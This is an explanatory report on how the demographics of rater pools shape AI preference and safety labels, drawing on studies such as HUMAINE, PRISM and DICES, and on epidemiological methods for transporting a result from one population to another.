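A model's group adjustment is the sum of three numbers, for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The probabilities are then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, where Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

The parameter ν is larger for qualities on which people often declare ties. The model estimates all the groups together and pulls adjustments based on little data towards zero, so that a few unusual votes don't produce a large group effect. The overall ranking is post-stratified, which means that it weights the group adjustments by each group's share of the two countries' populations in the census.

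Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Preferences varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% among the youngest.

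All three authors work for Prolific, which sells access to panels like this one and benefits if developers believe that demographics matter. They have published the data, so others can check the result. The strata were similar in size, at 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why the shift for age is about twice as large as the other two. But ranks exaggerate differences between models with close scores. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in opinion could move one of them several places.

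Participants also chose their topics. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, a model that is better on technology will rank higher among the young even if both groups would judge any given answer alike. HUMAINE can't separate differences in topic from differences in judgment, which matters to a developer who wants to reuse young people's labels on older people's questions.

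In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the responses from 1 to 100. The participants included samples matched to the British and American censuses on age, sex and ethnicity. People from different groups raised different topics. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Of the statistical tests linking identity to topic, 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. But even among people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who all asked whether God exists, individuals preferred different answers.

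Kirk and colleagues found rank changes at least as large as those in HUMAINE. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. But random samples of 100 people from the whole pool also produced very different rankings of the top ten models, so a seven-place difference in one region could be partly due to chance.

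They also simulated who gains when a small panel picks one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that served the US population less well than those picked by panels drawn from the whole census-matched sample. Panels of 100 White Americans did slightly better than the census-matched panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans when shown with three others.

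*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey that suggests collecting preferences country by country would not be enough, because values also vary widely within countries. YouGov, a polling company, recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among three responses to each of 60 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected responses that expressed different values, such as more traditional or more secular ones. Most people in each country were near the middle, but every country also had a substantial share of people near each extreme, so the average for Brazil would misdescribe many Brazilians.

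### Why the studies disagree

The wording of the question can halve the gap between groups' ratings. Rastogi and colleagues asked raters how harmful an image was to them and how harmful other people would find it. The gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 points on the first question and 0.20 on the second, and the gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09. The groups seem to differ more in their own reactions than in their guesses about other people's. A project that asks raters to predict what the public will find offensive should therefore find smaller group differences than one that asks for personal reactions.

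The measured gap between groups also depends on which items people rate, and researchers often choose items likely to divide them. Pei and Jurgens drew more comments from the middle of the offensiveness scale because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most there. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold some conversations about values or controversies, and the model rankings changed with the type of conversation. HUMAINE, which let people talk about anything, is closer to ordinary use. There, 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, and 65% of the comparisons on trust and safety ended in a tie. Gaps measured on provocative material therefore probably overstate the average gap across everyday conversations, but they may be about right for contested cases, which are the hardest for a safety filter to classify.

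Broad categories can make real differences cancel out. Brown and colleagues compared White with non-White raters, but in Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness data, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points above Asian raters, while Hispanic raters scored them 0.41 points below. A combined average would match none of the three groups. Similarly, a single "Asian" category would combine the South Asian women who flagged more conversations in Homan and colleagues' analysis with the East Asian women who flagged fewer.

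Narrow categories have the opposite problem of too few raters. If half of all Black raters and half of all White raters would call a conversation unsafe, a sample of 23 Black and 25 White raters, as in DICES, would still show a gap of more than 28 percentage points about one time in twenty. Across 350 such conversations, about 17 would show gaps that large by chance. Homan and colleagues open with a conversation alluding to lynching, which 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called unsafe. The history of lynching gives good reason to think that this gap is real, but nobody could reliably pick out the real gaps from a list of the largest ones.

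Comparisons between groups need the same caution. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated combinations of traits at the usual 5% level will find one significant difference on average, even if no real differences exist. Santy and colleagues guarded against this by requiring a p-value below about 0.00002 for each correlation, but a threshold that strict can miss real differences in small groups.

### The most consistent differences

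The table gives the direction of the main findings for the three traits that these studies measured most often.

| Labels | Women compared with men | Black compared with White raters | Older compared with younger raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot safety (Homan and colleagues) | Depends on ethnicity | No clear overall difference | Strong effect, direction unclear |
| Image harm (Rastogi and colleagues) | See more harm | See more harm | Almost no difference |
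| Offensive comments (Pei and Jurgens) | No clear difference | See more offence | See more offence after 60 |
| Toxic comments (*Like trainer, like bot?*) | See slightly less toxicity | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chatbot preferences (Petrova and colleagues) | Not analysed | Smaller rank shifts, by ethnicity | Largest rank shifts |

For judgements of harm and offence, the evidence is strongest for a gap between Black and White American raters. The gap runs in the same direction for images and comments, and Black raters were also the only broad group in the image study who shared a distinct view. Gender is a poor guide because its effect changes direction with the material. It is often the easiest trait to balance, but a developer who balances a pool by gender alone may correct very little.

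Age matters most for preferences between chatbots, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one study by a company with an interest in the result. There is conflicting evidence on whether age affects safety labels. Education has rarely made a clear difference to judgements of harm, but it has affected judgements of politeness.

Raters are most likely to disagree about stereotypes and content about a particular group. In the image study, the crowd and the experts disagreed more often over bias than over sexual or violent content. Groups probably disagree least about the safety of everyday requests for information, because these rarely contain anything objectionable, though people may still disagree about which answer they prefer.

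## If demographics explain so little of individual ratings, why does the make-up of the pool matter?

Even where groups differ on average, knowing a rater's demographics may barely help predict that rater's labels. Several teams have tried using demographics this way, and the gains have mostly been close to zero. Demographics can still matter, however, when a developer chooses a pool.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 American raters on 22,360 online comments. Their baseline model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each rater, trained on that rater's own labels. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for example, shared one, and did this separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they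 shuffled the raters among the groups at random, which kept the extra layers but removed their link to demographics.

The group layers made no significant difference. On a 100-point score that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight, the model's predictions of women's labels scored 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with shuffled groups. For men, the figures were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63.

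This doesn't show that the groups label alike. The average rater had supplied about 22 labels, and once a model has learned how a particular woman labels, adding her gender can improve its predictions only slightly. To avoid this problem, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on labels from five datasets and tested it on raters who were not in the training data. Age, gender, race and education still added almost nothing. The traits did help with raters the model had seen before, but mainly when a rater's combination of traits was unique and so identified that person.

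Hu and Collier (2024) found in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that rater traits explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in labels across ten datasets, while similar traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012. The 10.6% figure came from the dataset that the 2023 experiment had sampled, and it included the effects of raters' attitudes and habits as well as their demographics.

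### What averaging removes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, resolve most of the puzzle by splitting each label, coded 1 for offensive and 0 for not, into three parts:

label = item's baseline + group deviation + individual residual

The baseline is the share of a broad pool who would call the item offensive. The group deviation is how much higher or lower that share is among people with the rater's traits. The residual is the rest of the individual rating, and it averages zero among people with the same traits.

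Suppose 40% of a broad pool would call a post offensive, but 55% of one group would, a group deviation of 0.15. With "offensive" coded as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, the label from a group member who calls the post offensive is 1 = 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.45, and the label from one who doesn't is 0 = 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.55. The last term in each sum is the individual residual. It is at least three times the size of the group deviation, so even someone who knew the deviation exactly would predict individual labels badly.

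If the raters' residuals are independent, averaging over n raters reduces the residual variance from σ², its value for one rater, to σ²/n, but it doesn't reduce the group deviation. A hundred raters from the group in the example would give an average near 55%, and a thousand would give one even nearer, although the figure for the broad pool is 40%.

This also explains why tests on individual labels miss useful information. Suppose σ² = 0.21 and demographics let a model halve its error in estimating an item's share, from 10 percentage points to 5. Its mean squared error against single labels falls from 0.220 to 0.2125, or about 3%. Against the average of 81 raters, it falls from 0.0126 to 0.0051, or about 60%.

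Wang and colleagues measured how much demographics explain differences between raters in three datasets. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among ratings of the same item in D3CODE, which has offensiveness labels from 21 countries. The maximum was 2.6% in POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens's dataset, and 1.7% in DICES. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was 63–71%.

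Agreement is an insensitive measure, so a difference of 3.1 points can reflect a much larger gap between groups. For two equally large groups, the difference in agreement is the square of the gap between the shares of each group that call an item offensive. If those shares are 59% and 41%, the gap is 18 points, but raters from the same group agree only about 3 points more often than raters from different groups (0.18² ≈ 0.03).

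They also compared language models that received only a post with models that also received the rater's demographic profile. In one version, the model had to reason about how the profile might affect the rater's reaction. For models prompted without further training, accuracy on individual labels was 58.7% without profiles and 58.8% with profiles and reasoning. When they averaged the predictions for all of an item's raters, the mean squared error in the predicted share fell from 0.191 to 0.128. In the same comparison for models trained for the task, individual accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 56.5%, while the error in the share fell from 0.120 to 0.075.

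Some of that gain is probably mechanical. A model that receives only the post should give the same yes or no for every rater, so its predicted share is 0% or 100%, which is far off when raters disagree. Adding profiles makes the answers vary and would move the prediction towards the middle even if the profiles were random. A shuffled control like the one in the 2023 experiment would help to separate this effect from any gain due to the profiles' content. The prompted models' direct estimates of the share, which could take values in between, also improved, with the error falling from 0.065 to 0.050. But all these tests used the dataset's own raters as the "population", so none of them tested transfer to other people. The differences in the human labels are better evidence that the pool matters than the models' gains.

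### Two opposite mistakes

Correlations between groups can differ greatly from correlations between individuals. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used US census data to correlate race with illiteracy. The correlation was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions. Immigrants were somewhat more likely than other people to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619). Inferring how individuals behave from figures about groups is now called the *ecological fallacy*. A developer would commit it by assuming from group averages that a particular Black rater must find a comment more offensive than a particular White rater does.

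Demographics predict individual ratings badly, but it is a mistake to ignore the pool's make-up for that reason. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a simple example in *This well-known paradox of R-squared is still buggin me* (2024). Suppose one state votes 55–45 for the Democrats and another of equal size votes 55–45 for the Republicans. A voter's state explains only 1% of the variation in individual votes, but the two states elect different parties.

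Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, found something similar in baseball. Differences in skill between major-league batters explain about a third of 1% of the variation in whether a batter gets a hit on one attempt, though psychologists at Yale had guessed 25%. Skill still matters over a season because its effects add up. Abelson argued that small influences should be taken seriously in this way only where they accumulate. They can accumulate in a rater pool, because a group that is stricter about one kind of content moves the average in the same direction on every item of that kind.

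### How far off the average can be

The size of the error depends on how much the groups differ and how badly the pool misrepresents them. If raters in each group label, on average, like members of the same group in the target population, then

pool average − target average = Σ (p − q) × m

The sum is over the groups, where p is a group's share of the pool, q is its share of the target population, and m is its average label. For the earlier pool that was 90% under 40, the error is (0.9 − 0.5) × 30 + (0.1 − 0.5) × 60 = −12 points, even though age explains less than 4% of the variation in that pool's labels.

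Often a developer knows how much variation a trait explains but not each group's average. That is enough for an upper limit. Let w = q/p be the weight that each rater in a group would need for the pool to match the target. The average weight in the pool is 1, so the sum above equals minus the covariance between w and m across the pool's raters. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

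|error| ≤ SD(w) × SD(m), where SD(m) = √(share of variation explained × variance of the labels)

Suppose a pool is split 80–20 between two groups that are equally large in the target population. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and their standard deviation is 0.75. If the pool divides evenly on an item, the variance of a yes-or-no label is 0.25. If the trait explains 6.2% of that variance, SD(m) is √(0.062 × 0.25), or about 0.125. The error is then at most 0.75 × 0.125, which is about 9 percentage points.

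The table repeats the calculation with the largest figure that Wang and colleagues found for each dataset.

| Dataset | Variation explained | Gap between the two groups | Largest error in the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D3CODE | 6.2% | 31 points | 9 points |
| POPQUORN | 2.6% | 20 points | 6 points |
| DICES | 1.7% | 16 points | 5 points |

The error equals the limit when there are only two groups, but it is usually smaller when there are more, such as 21 countries, because the most under-represented groups don't always have the most unusual views. A more lopsided pool raises the limit. The formula also requires raters from every group, since no weight can make up for a missing group.

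### Which results change

An error of this size would leave most majority verdicts unchanged. In the 80–20 example with 6.2% explained, a verdict can flip only if the pool's share is between about 41% and 59%. With 1.7% explained, the range narrows to about 45–55%. Across the three datasets, 16.9% of items had a share between 40% and 60%. Even if every item's share were off by the full nine points in the same direction, only the close items on one side of 50% would flip, or roughly 8% of the total.

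In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) also found that demographics matter most for contested items. They trained models to predict individual hate speech labels and scored the models by how often they ranked a comment labelled hateful above one labelled non-hateful. When raters agreed on most training comments but disagreed on many test comments, adding demographics raised the score from 64.7% to 66.0%, while adding shuffled demographics slightly lowered it. On a split of the data without this pattern, adding demographics changed the score by −0.01 points. But the link between the gain from demographics and disagreement in the test data almost vanished when they removed the "unclear" labels, so it may depend on having a middle option.

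An unrepresentative pool distorts estimated probabilities more than yes-or-no accuracy. If 70% of users would call a reply unsafe but 77% of the pool does, the verdict is "unsafe" either way, and it matches the same 70% of users. But a filter that blocks anything above 75% would block the reply only if it used the pool's figure. The same error in a preference label would raise the reward model's best-fitting score difference between the two responses from 0.85 to 1.21, so training would push harder towards the more popular one.

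Averages over a whole dataset can also hide much larger gaps on individual items. If a trait explained 17% of the variation on one item in ten and nothing on the others, the average would be 1.7%, the same as the DICES figure. The 80–20 pool would then be right about nine items and up to 15 points off on the tenth. A group can even differ from other raters in opposite directions on different items. In D3CODE, raters from Japan call fewer posts offensive overall than other raters do, but Wang and colleagues describe a post about a sensitive historical topic that a Japanese rater found offensive and most raters did not.

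The effect of the pool's make-up also depends on the type of label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) compared how Americans of different political ideologies labelled social media posts about US elections. The association between ideology and labelling, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.06 for "conspiracy", 0.17 for "hate speech" and 0.27 for "speculation". Squaring these figures gives the share of variation explained, which is less than 1% for conspiracy and about 7% for speculation. Balancing the pool by ideology would therefore change the speculation labels much more than the conspiracy labels.

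### What the limit leaves out

Each figure in the table covers one recorded trait. Several traits together can explain more than any one alone, and a pool can be unbalanced on all of them. The calculation also assumes that raters and users with the same recorded traits would, on average, give the same label.

Even the strongest trait in D3CODE leaves almost 94% of the variation within items unexplained. Much of that variation is harmless if it is individual and cancels out in the average. But Hu and Collier suggest that some of the unexplained variation comes from personality, moral and political beliefs, and personal experience, which most datasets don't record. If an unrecorded belief explained 20% of the variation, and the pool were split 80–20 on it while users were split evenly, the average could be off by about 17 points even after the developer matched the pool on every recorded trait.

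## When does epidemiology allow a result to be moved to another population?

When epidemiologists apply a trial's result to patients who weren't in it, they too have to assume that people with the same recorded traits respond alike on average. They have worked out what else they must assume and when no correction can work.

The Physicians' Health Study tested aspirin against heart disease in male American doctors. So few participants died of cardiovascular disease that the 1988 preliminary report questioned whether the benefit would extend to doctors who had not taken part, or to American men who weren't doctors. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, distinguish the two problems. Extending the result to a doctor who declined to join is *generalising*, because he still belongs to the population from which the study drew its participants. A bus driver was ineligible,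 so the result would have to be *transported* to him, as it would to any target population partly or wholly outside the one sampled.

The distinction can blur in practice. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, places the two on a continuum because study and target populations usually partly overlap. The calculations are also much the same for both.

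Demographers were already using some of the arithmetic a century ago, when they adjusted rates for differences in age, a method known as standardisation. The theory of when such an adjustment is right came much later. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) complains that methodologists had long listed "threats" to applying a study elsewhere without stating the conditions that would justify it, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Around 2010, epidemiologists began adapting weighting methods they had developed for other sources of bias, and in 2011 Pearl and Bareinboim published a formal account of transportability.

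### The conditions

Researchers need the recorded traits, treatment and outcome for each person in the study, but only the traits for the target population, as Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*. This makes the method attractive for a new drug that nobody in the target population has taken yet.

In the usual notation, S = 1 marks people in the study and S = 0 people in the target population. W stands for the recorded traits, A for the treatment a person received and Y for the outcome. Y_a is the outcome a person would have under treatment a, whether or not they received it. The aim is to find E(Y_a | S = 0), the average outcome if everyone in the target population received treatment a.

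The result must first be right for the people in the study, which epidemiologists call *internal validity*. Patients who received a treatment have to be comparable with other participants who share their traits:

E(Y_a | W, A=a, S=1) = E(Y_a | W, S=1)

Random assignment makes the treatment groups comparable. Every kind of participant must also have had some chance of receiving each treatment, Pr(A=a | W, S=1) > 0, and the treatment must be well defined, so that the outcome of a patient who received treatment a is Y_a.

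*External consistency* means that being in the study makes no difference in itself. If Y_{a,s} is a person's outcome under treatment a in population s, then

Y_{a,s} = Y_a for both values of s

This fails if trial staff phone patients every week to remind them to take their tablets and ordinary clinics don't. It also fails if people behave differently because researchers are watching them (a Hawthorne effect).

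*Exchangeability* between the populations means that people with the same recorded traits would have the same average outcome in either one:

E(Y_a | W, S=1) = E(Y_a | W, S=0)

*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) puts a slightly stronger version of this assumption in practical terms, requiring W to include every trait that both affects the outcome and has a different distribution in the two populations. Researchers studying heart disease can therefore leave out eye colour if it doesn't affect the disease, or smoking if it is equally common in both populations. Dahabreh and colleagues call exchangeability "a strong and untestable assumption", because researchers don't have the target population's outcomes.

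*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every relevant kind of person in the target population also occurs in the study:

Pr(S=1 | W=w) > 0 for every w with Pr(W=w | S=0) > 0

A trial that enrolled only people under 70 provides no direct evidence about 80-year-olds. But it is harmless for a trial to include 30-year-olds when the target population has none, because the researchers can give those participants no weight.

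Webster-Clark and colleagues' formula has this condition backwards, requiring every kind of study participant to occur in the target population. Their verbal definition is correct, and so is their later remark that only the target patients need counterparts in the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues require every kind of person in the target population to occur in the study, as do Degtiar and Rose (2021) in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*. Ung, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a good reason to swap the values of S in the formula. In *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure*, they bring outside data into a trial, so their target population is labelled S = 1.

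When all the conditions hold, the target average is

E(Y_a | S=0) = Σ E(Y | W=w, A=a, S=1) × Pr(W=w | S=0)

The sum runs over every combination of traits w. Exchangeability allows researchers to replace each target group's unknown average with the average of the matching group in the study. Internal validity allows them to estimate that average from the group's participants who received the treatment, and overlap ensures that each matching group has such participants.

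Suppose that 10% of patients under 65 and 30% of older patients who take a drug have a stroke within ten years. In a trial where 80% of the patients are under 65, the overall risk is 14%. In a target population where only 40% are under 65, it is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%.

Exchangeability becomes more plausible as researchers record more traits, but overlap becomes harder to achieve. Ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 combinations, and a trial may have nobody in many of them. Eligibility rules can make the two conditions incompatible. If a trial excluded people with kidney disease, and kidney disease affects the outcome, then W has to include it and overlap fails for every kidney patient in the target population. Degtiar and Rose give the example of moving results from teaching hospitals to community clinics. No patient in the study attended a community clinic, so researchers can't adjust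 for the type of hospital and have to argue that it makes no difference once they have accounted for the other traits.

How researchers collect the target sample also affects which average they can estimate. When a trial takes place inside a larger cohort that includes people who declined to join, researchers can estimate the average for the whole cohort. In other studies, they add a separate sample of outsiders without knowing what fraction of all outsiders it contains. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019), in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial*, show that researchers can then estimate the average for outsiders but not for participants and outsiders combined, because the ratio of participants to outsiders in the merged dataset is arbitrary.

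### Selection diagrams

To decide which traits belong in W, researchers can draw a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Pearl and Bareinboim's *selection diagram* adds square nodes, each with an arrow into a variable that may arise differently in the two populations. If no square node points to a variable, the researcher is assuming that the process behind that variable is the same in both populations. Transferring a result depends on these assumptions. If a square node pointed to every variable, the study would provide no usable information about the target population.

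In Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. Age affects the outcome. The only square node points to age, so the diagram encodes the assumption that the treatment works the same way in both cities for people of the same age. The result for New York is then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

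Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group, and the sum runs over age groups. The expression do(x) means that researchers set the treatment instead of observing who chose it, and the star marks New York. The first term comes from the trial and the second from New York's population figures. This is the same calculation as in the stroke example, with age as the only trait.

New Yorkers might also be more inclined to seek the treatment, which would add a square node pointing to x. That node doesn't change the formula, because the trial assigned treatment at random instead of letting patients choose.

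The formula changes if z is language proficiency instead of age. Suppose proficiency has no effect on the outcome but tends to rise with age, and nobody recorded age. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that a difference in proficiency between the cities can then arise in two ways, and that data on proficiency, treatment and outcome can't distinguish them.

In an invented example, the treatment helps 10% of older people and 2% of younger people, and Los Angeles has equal numbers of each. In that city, 80% of the older people and 20% of the younger people are proficient. The treatment therefore helps 8.4% of proficient people, 3.6% of the others and 6% overall. In New York, 70% of people are proficient, so weighting by proficiency gives 0.7 × 8.4 + 0.3 × 3.6, or about 7%.

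If New Yorkers are no older but learn the language younger, the true figure is still 6%. The correct formula is then P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)), and weighting by proficiency introduces an error. If New York has more proficient people because it has more older people, the true figure is about 8.7%, and weighting by proficiency corrects only part of the difference. So matching two populations on a trait that only accompanies the real cause can make an estimate better or worse, depending on why the trait differs.

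A different formula applies when the treatment itself changes z. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks partly by lowering cholesterol, and people's cholesterol responds less to it in the target population. The square node then points to cholesterol, and the formula becomes

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now the proportions of people at each cholesterol level among those in the target population who already take the drug, not among everyone there. Suppose treated trial patients have a 5% risk of a heart attack if their cholesterol ends up low and a 15% risk if it stays high. If 60% end up low, their overall risk is 9%. If only 40% of people taking the drug in the target population end up low, the risk there is 11%. The formula is valid only if no hidden cause affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol.

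Sometimes no formula exists for moving a result to another population. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if every causal model that fits the diagram and the available data gives the same answer for the target population. Two models that fit equally well but give different answers are enough to show that an effect isn't transportable. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives two such models for the smallest diagram that prevents transport. In that diagram, a hidden trait affects both the outcome and who takes the treatment, and a square node points to the outcome.

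In a medical version of their proof, half of each population carries a hidden trait. When people choose for themselves, carriers take a drug and nobody else does. In the study population, carriers recover only without the drug, and everyone else recovers only with it. So nobody recovers when people choose for themselves, but half of each arm recovers in a randomised trial. In the target population, researchers can observe only what happens when people choose for themselves, and everyone recovers.

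At least two explanations fit the trial and the observations from both populations exactly. Everyone in the target population may recover whatever they take, or the pattern there may be reversed, so that carriers recover only with the drug and other people only without it. If everyone there took the drug, all of them would recover under the first explanation and half under the second. Collecting more of the same data would not show which explanation is right.

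Bareinboim and Pearl also proved that such obstacles always appear in the diagram as a structure they call an s-hedge. An effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it or for part of it. Their algorithm takes a selection diagram and returns either a correct formula or an s-hedge. It is *complete*, meaning that if it finds no formula, no other method could find one without further assumptions.

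The theory behind moving a result to another population is the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) describes the aim as separating the do(x) terms from the terms that involve differences between the populations. Researchers can then take the do(x) terms from the trial and estimate the other terms by observing the target population.

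These proofs show what follows from a diagram, assuming the diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that drawing one takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, because the researcher also has to judge where the populations differ. If the researcher wrongly leaves out an arrow, the resulting formula can be mathematically correct and still give the wrong answer.

### Which traits to adjust for

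Researchers often need to account for fewer traits when they move a difference between treatments to another population than when they move an average outcome. Suppose that 10% of untreated non-smokers and 30% of untreated smokers have a heart attack, and that a drug lowers both risks by 5 percentage points. Smokers make up 20% of the study population and 60% of the target population.

| | Untreated risk | Treated risk | Difference | Ratio |
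| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study population | 14% | 9% | 5 points | 0.64 |
| Target population | 22% | 17% | 5 points | 0.77 |

A researcher who never recorded smoking would get the difference in risk right for the target population but underestimate both risks by 8 points. Smoking raises the risk equally with and without the drug, so it cancels out when one risk is subtracted from the other. Only a trait that changes the size of the effect, called an *effect modifier*, can make the difference vary between populations. Researchers therefore need to record only the effect modifiers whose distribution differs between the populations if they want to move the difference. To move an average outcome, such as the share of users who would call an item unsafe, they need every differing trait that predicts the outcome.

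Whether a trait is an effect modifier depends on how researchers express the effect. In the table, the difference is constant but the ratio isn't. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of the opposite, on drugs for high blood pressure. Over five years, treatment lowered the risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% in patients at mild baseline risk and from 20% to 12% in those at moderate risk. The ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but the reductions are 0.6 and 8 percentage points. If 10% of a population were at moderate risk and the rest at mild risk, the average reduction would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.6, or about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 in the original patients.

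Colnet and colleagues show that the risk difference is generally the easiest measure to move, because moving it requires accounting for only the effect modifiers that differ between the populations. Moving other measures usually requires accounting for every predictor of the outcome that differs, except in special cases such as this one, where the ratio is constant.

Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, doubt that researchers can often record every cause of an outcome that differs between two populations. They think this is plausible mainly when the investigators chose the participants themselves, with known probabilities for each group. They imagine a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. If the target population differs in some unrecorded cause of heart disease, researchers can't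 use the trial to predict how many people there will fall ill. Most people would still expect homeopathy to have no effect in that population, and the weaker assumption about differences allows that conclusion.

Ung and colleagues apply both assumptions to psoriasis, a skin disease. One trial compared the drugs etanercept and ustekinumab, and another compared ustekinumab with a placebo. Neither compared etanercept with a placebo. Suppose, using invented figures for otherwise similar patients, that 55% improved on etanercept and 70% on ustekinumab in the first trial. In the second, 65% improved on ustekinumab and 5% on the placebo. If average outcomes carry over between the trials, researchers can use the second trial's placebo result directly, and etanercept's advantage over the placebo is 55 − 5 = 50 percentage points.

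But the two ustekinumab groups differ by 5 points, which suggests that average outcomes don't carry over. If only the differences between treatments do, the advantage is (55 − 70) − (5 − 65) = 45 points. Because each difference is measured against ustekinumab, anything that raised improvement rates equally across the first trial cancels out. If average outcomes carry over, so do the differences between them, but differences can carry over even when average outcomes don't.

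Webster-Clark and colleagues warn that adjusting for every available trait can make the estimate less precise when some traits are unnecessary, and that rare combinations of traits can reduce the overlap between the two populations. Choosing a smaller set requires knowing which traits modify the effect on the chosen scale, which a selection diagram can't show. They note that in practice the choice often depends on sample size and which traits both datasets contain.

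### A breast cancer trial and later patients

Webster-Clark and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure with a trial that compared paclitaxel with a combination of doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide as chemotherapy after breast cancer surgery. They obtained data on 3,871 women who had joined the trial between 2002 and 2010, though their table of characteristics covers 3,487. All the women had cancer in at most three of the lymph nodes under the arm. The target population was 46,739 women in a national registry who met the same lymph node limit and were diagnosed between 2018 and 2022. Nobody could belong to both groups, so this is a case of transporting.

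Both datasets had to describe the women in the same way, so the less detailed dataset determined the categories. The trial had age only in six bands. It also had no result for HER2, a protein that affects how breast cancer behaves, in 53% of the women, compared with 10% in the registry, so the team combined "negative" and "unknown" into one category.

They then adjusted for eight traits, including age, race, tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes. One method weighted the trial patients to resemble the registry patients. The other used an *outcome model*, which predicts outcomes from traits, and averaged its predictions over the registry patients. The first attempt at weighting left the age groups unbalanced, so the team allowed age to interact with the other traits. This improved the balance for age, but the balance for other traits was still imperfect.

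| Trait | Trial | Registry | Trial after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 60 or over | 25.6% | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Hormone receptor-negative cancer | 32.2% | 10.8% | 10.8% |
| No affected lymph nodes | 90.5% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Three affected lymph nodes | 0.7% | 1.8% | 2.9% |

Weighting overcorrected the share of women with no affected lymph nodes, which was 8 percentage points too high in the trial before weighting and 5 points too low afterwards. Webster-Clark and colleagues attribute this kind of imbalance to large differences between the trial and the target population in traits such as age and HER2 status. The trial had only 25 women with three affected nodes, so a few heavily weighted women could easily distort that group's share.

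In the trial, 7.3% of the women on paclitaxel and 5.9% of those on the combination died within six years, a difference of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.2; the death rates are rounded). For the registry population, weighting gave a difference of 2.4 points (−0.3 to 5.5) and the outcome model gave 2.6 (−0.1 to 5.4). The combination's advantage may be about twice as large in that population, but all three intervals include zero, and the two for the registry are about 50% wider than the trial's.

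The agreement between the two methods is mildly reassuring, since they could have gone wrong in different ways. But both use the same eight traits, so neither accounts for differences that those traits don't record. The combined HER2 category probably conceals one such difference. If HER2-positive cancer was as common among untested trial patients as among tested ones, about 8% of all the women in the trial had it but were counted as "negative/unknown". The same calculation for the registry gives about 1%.

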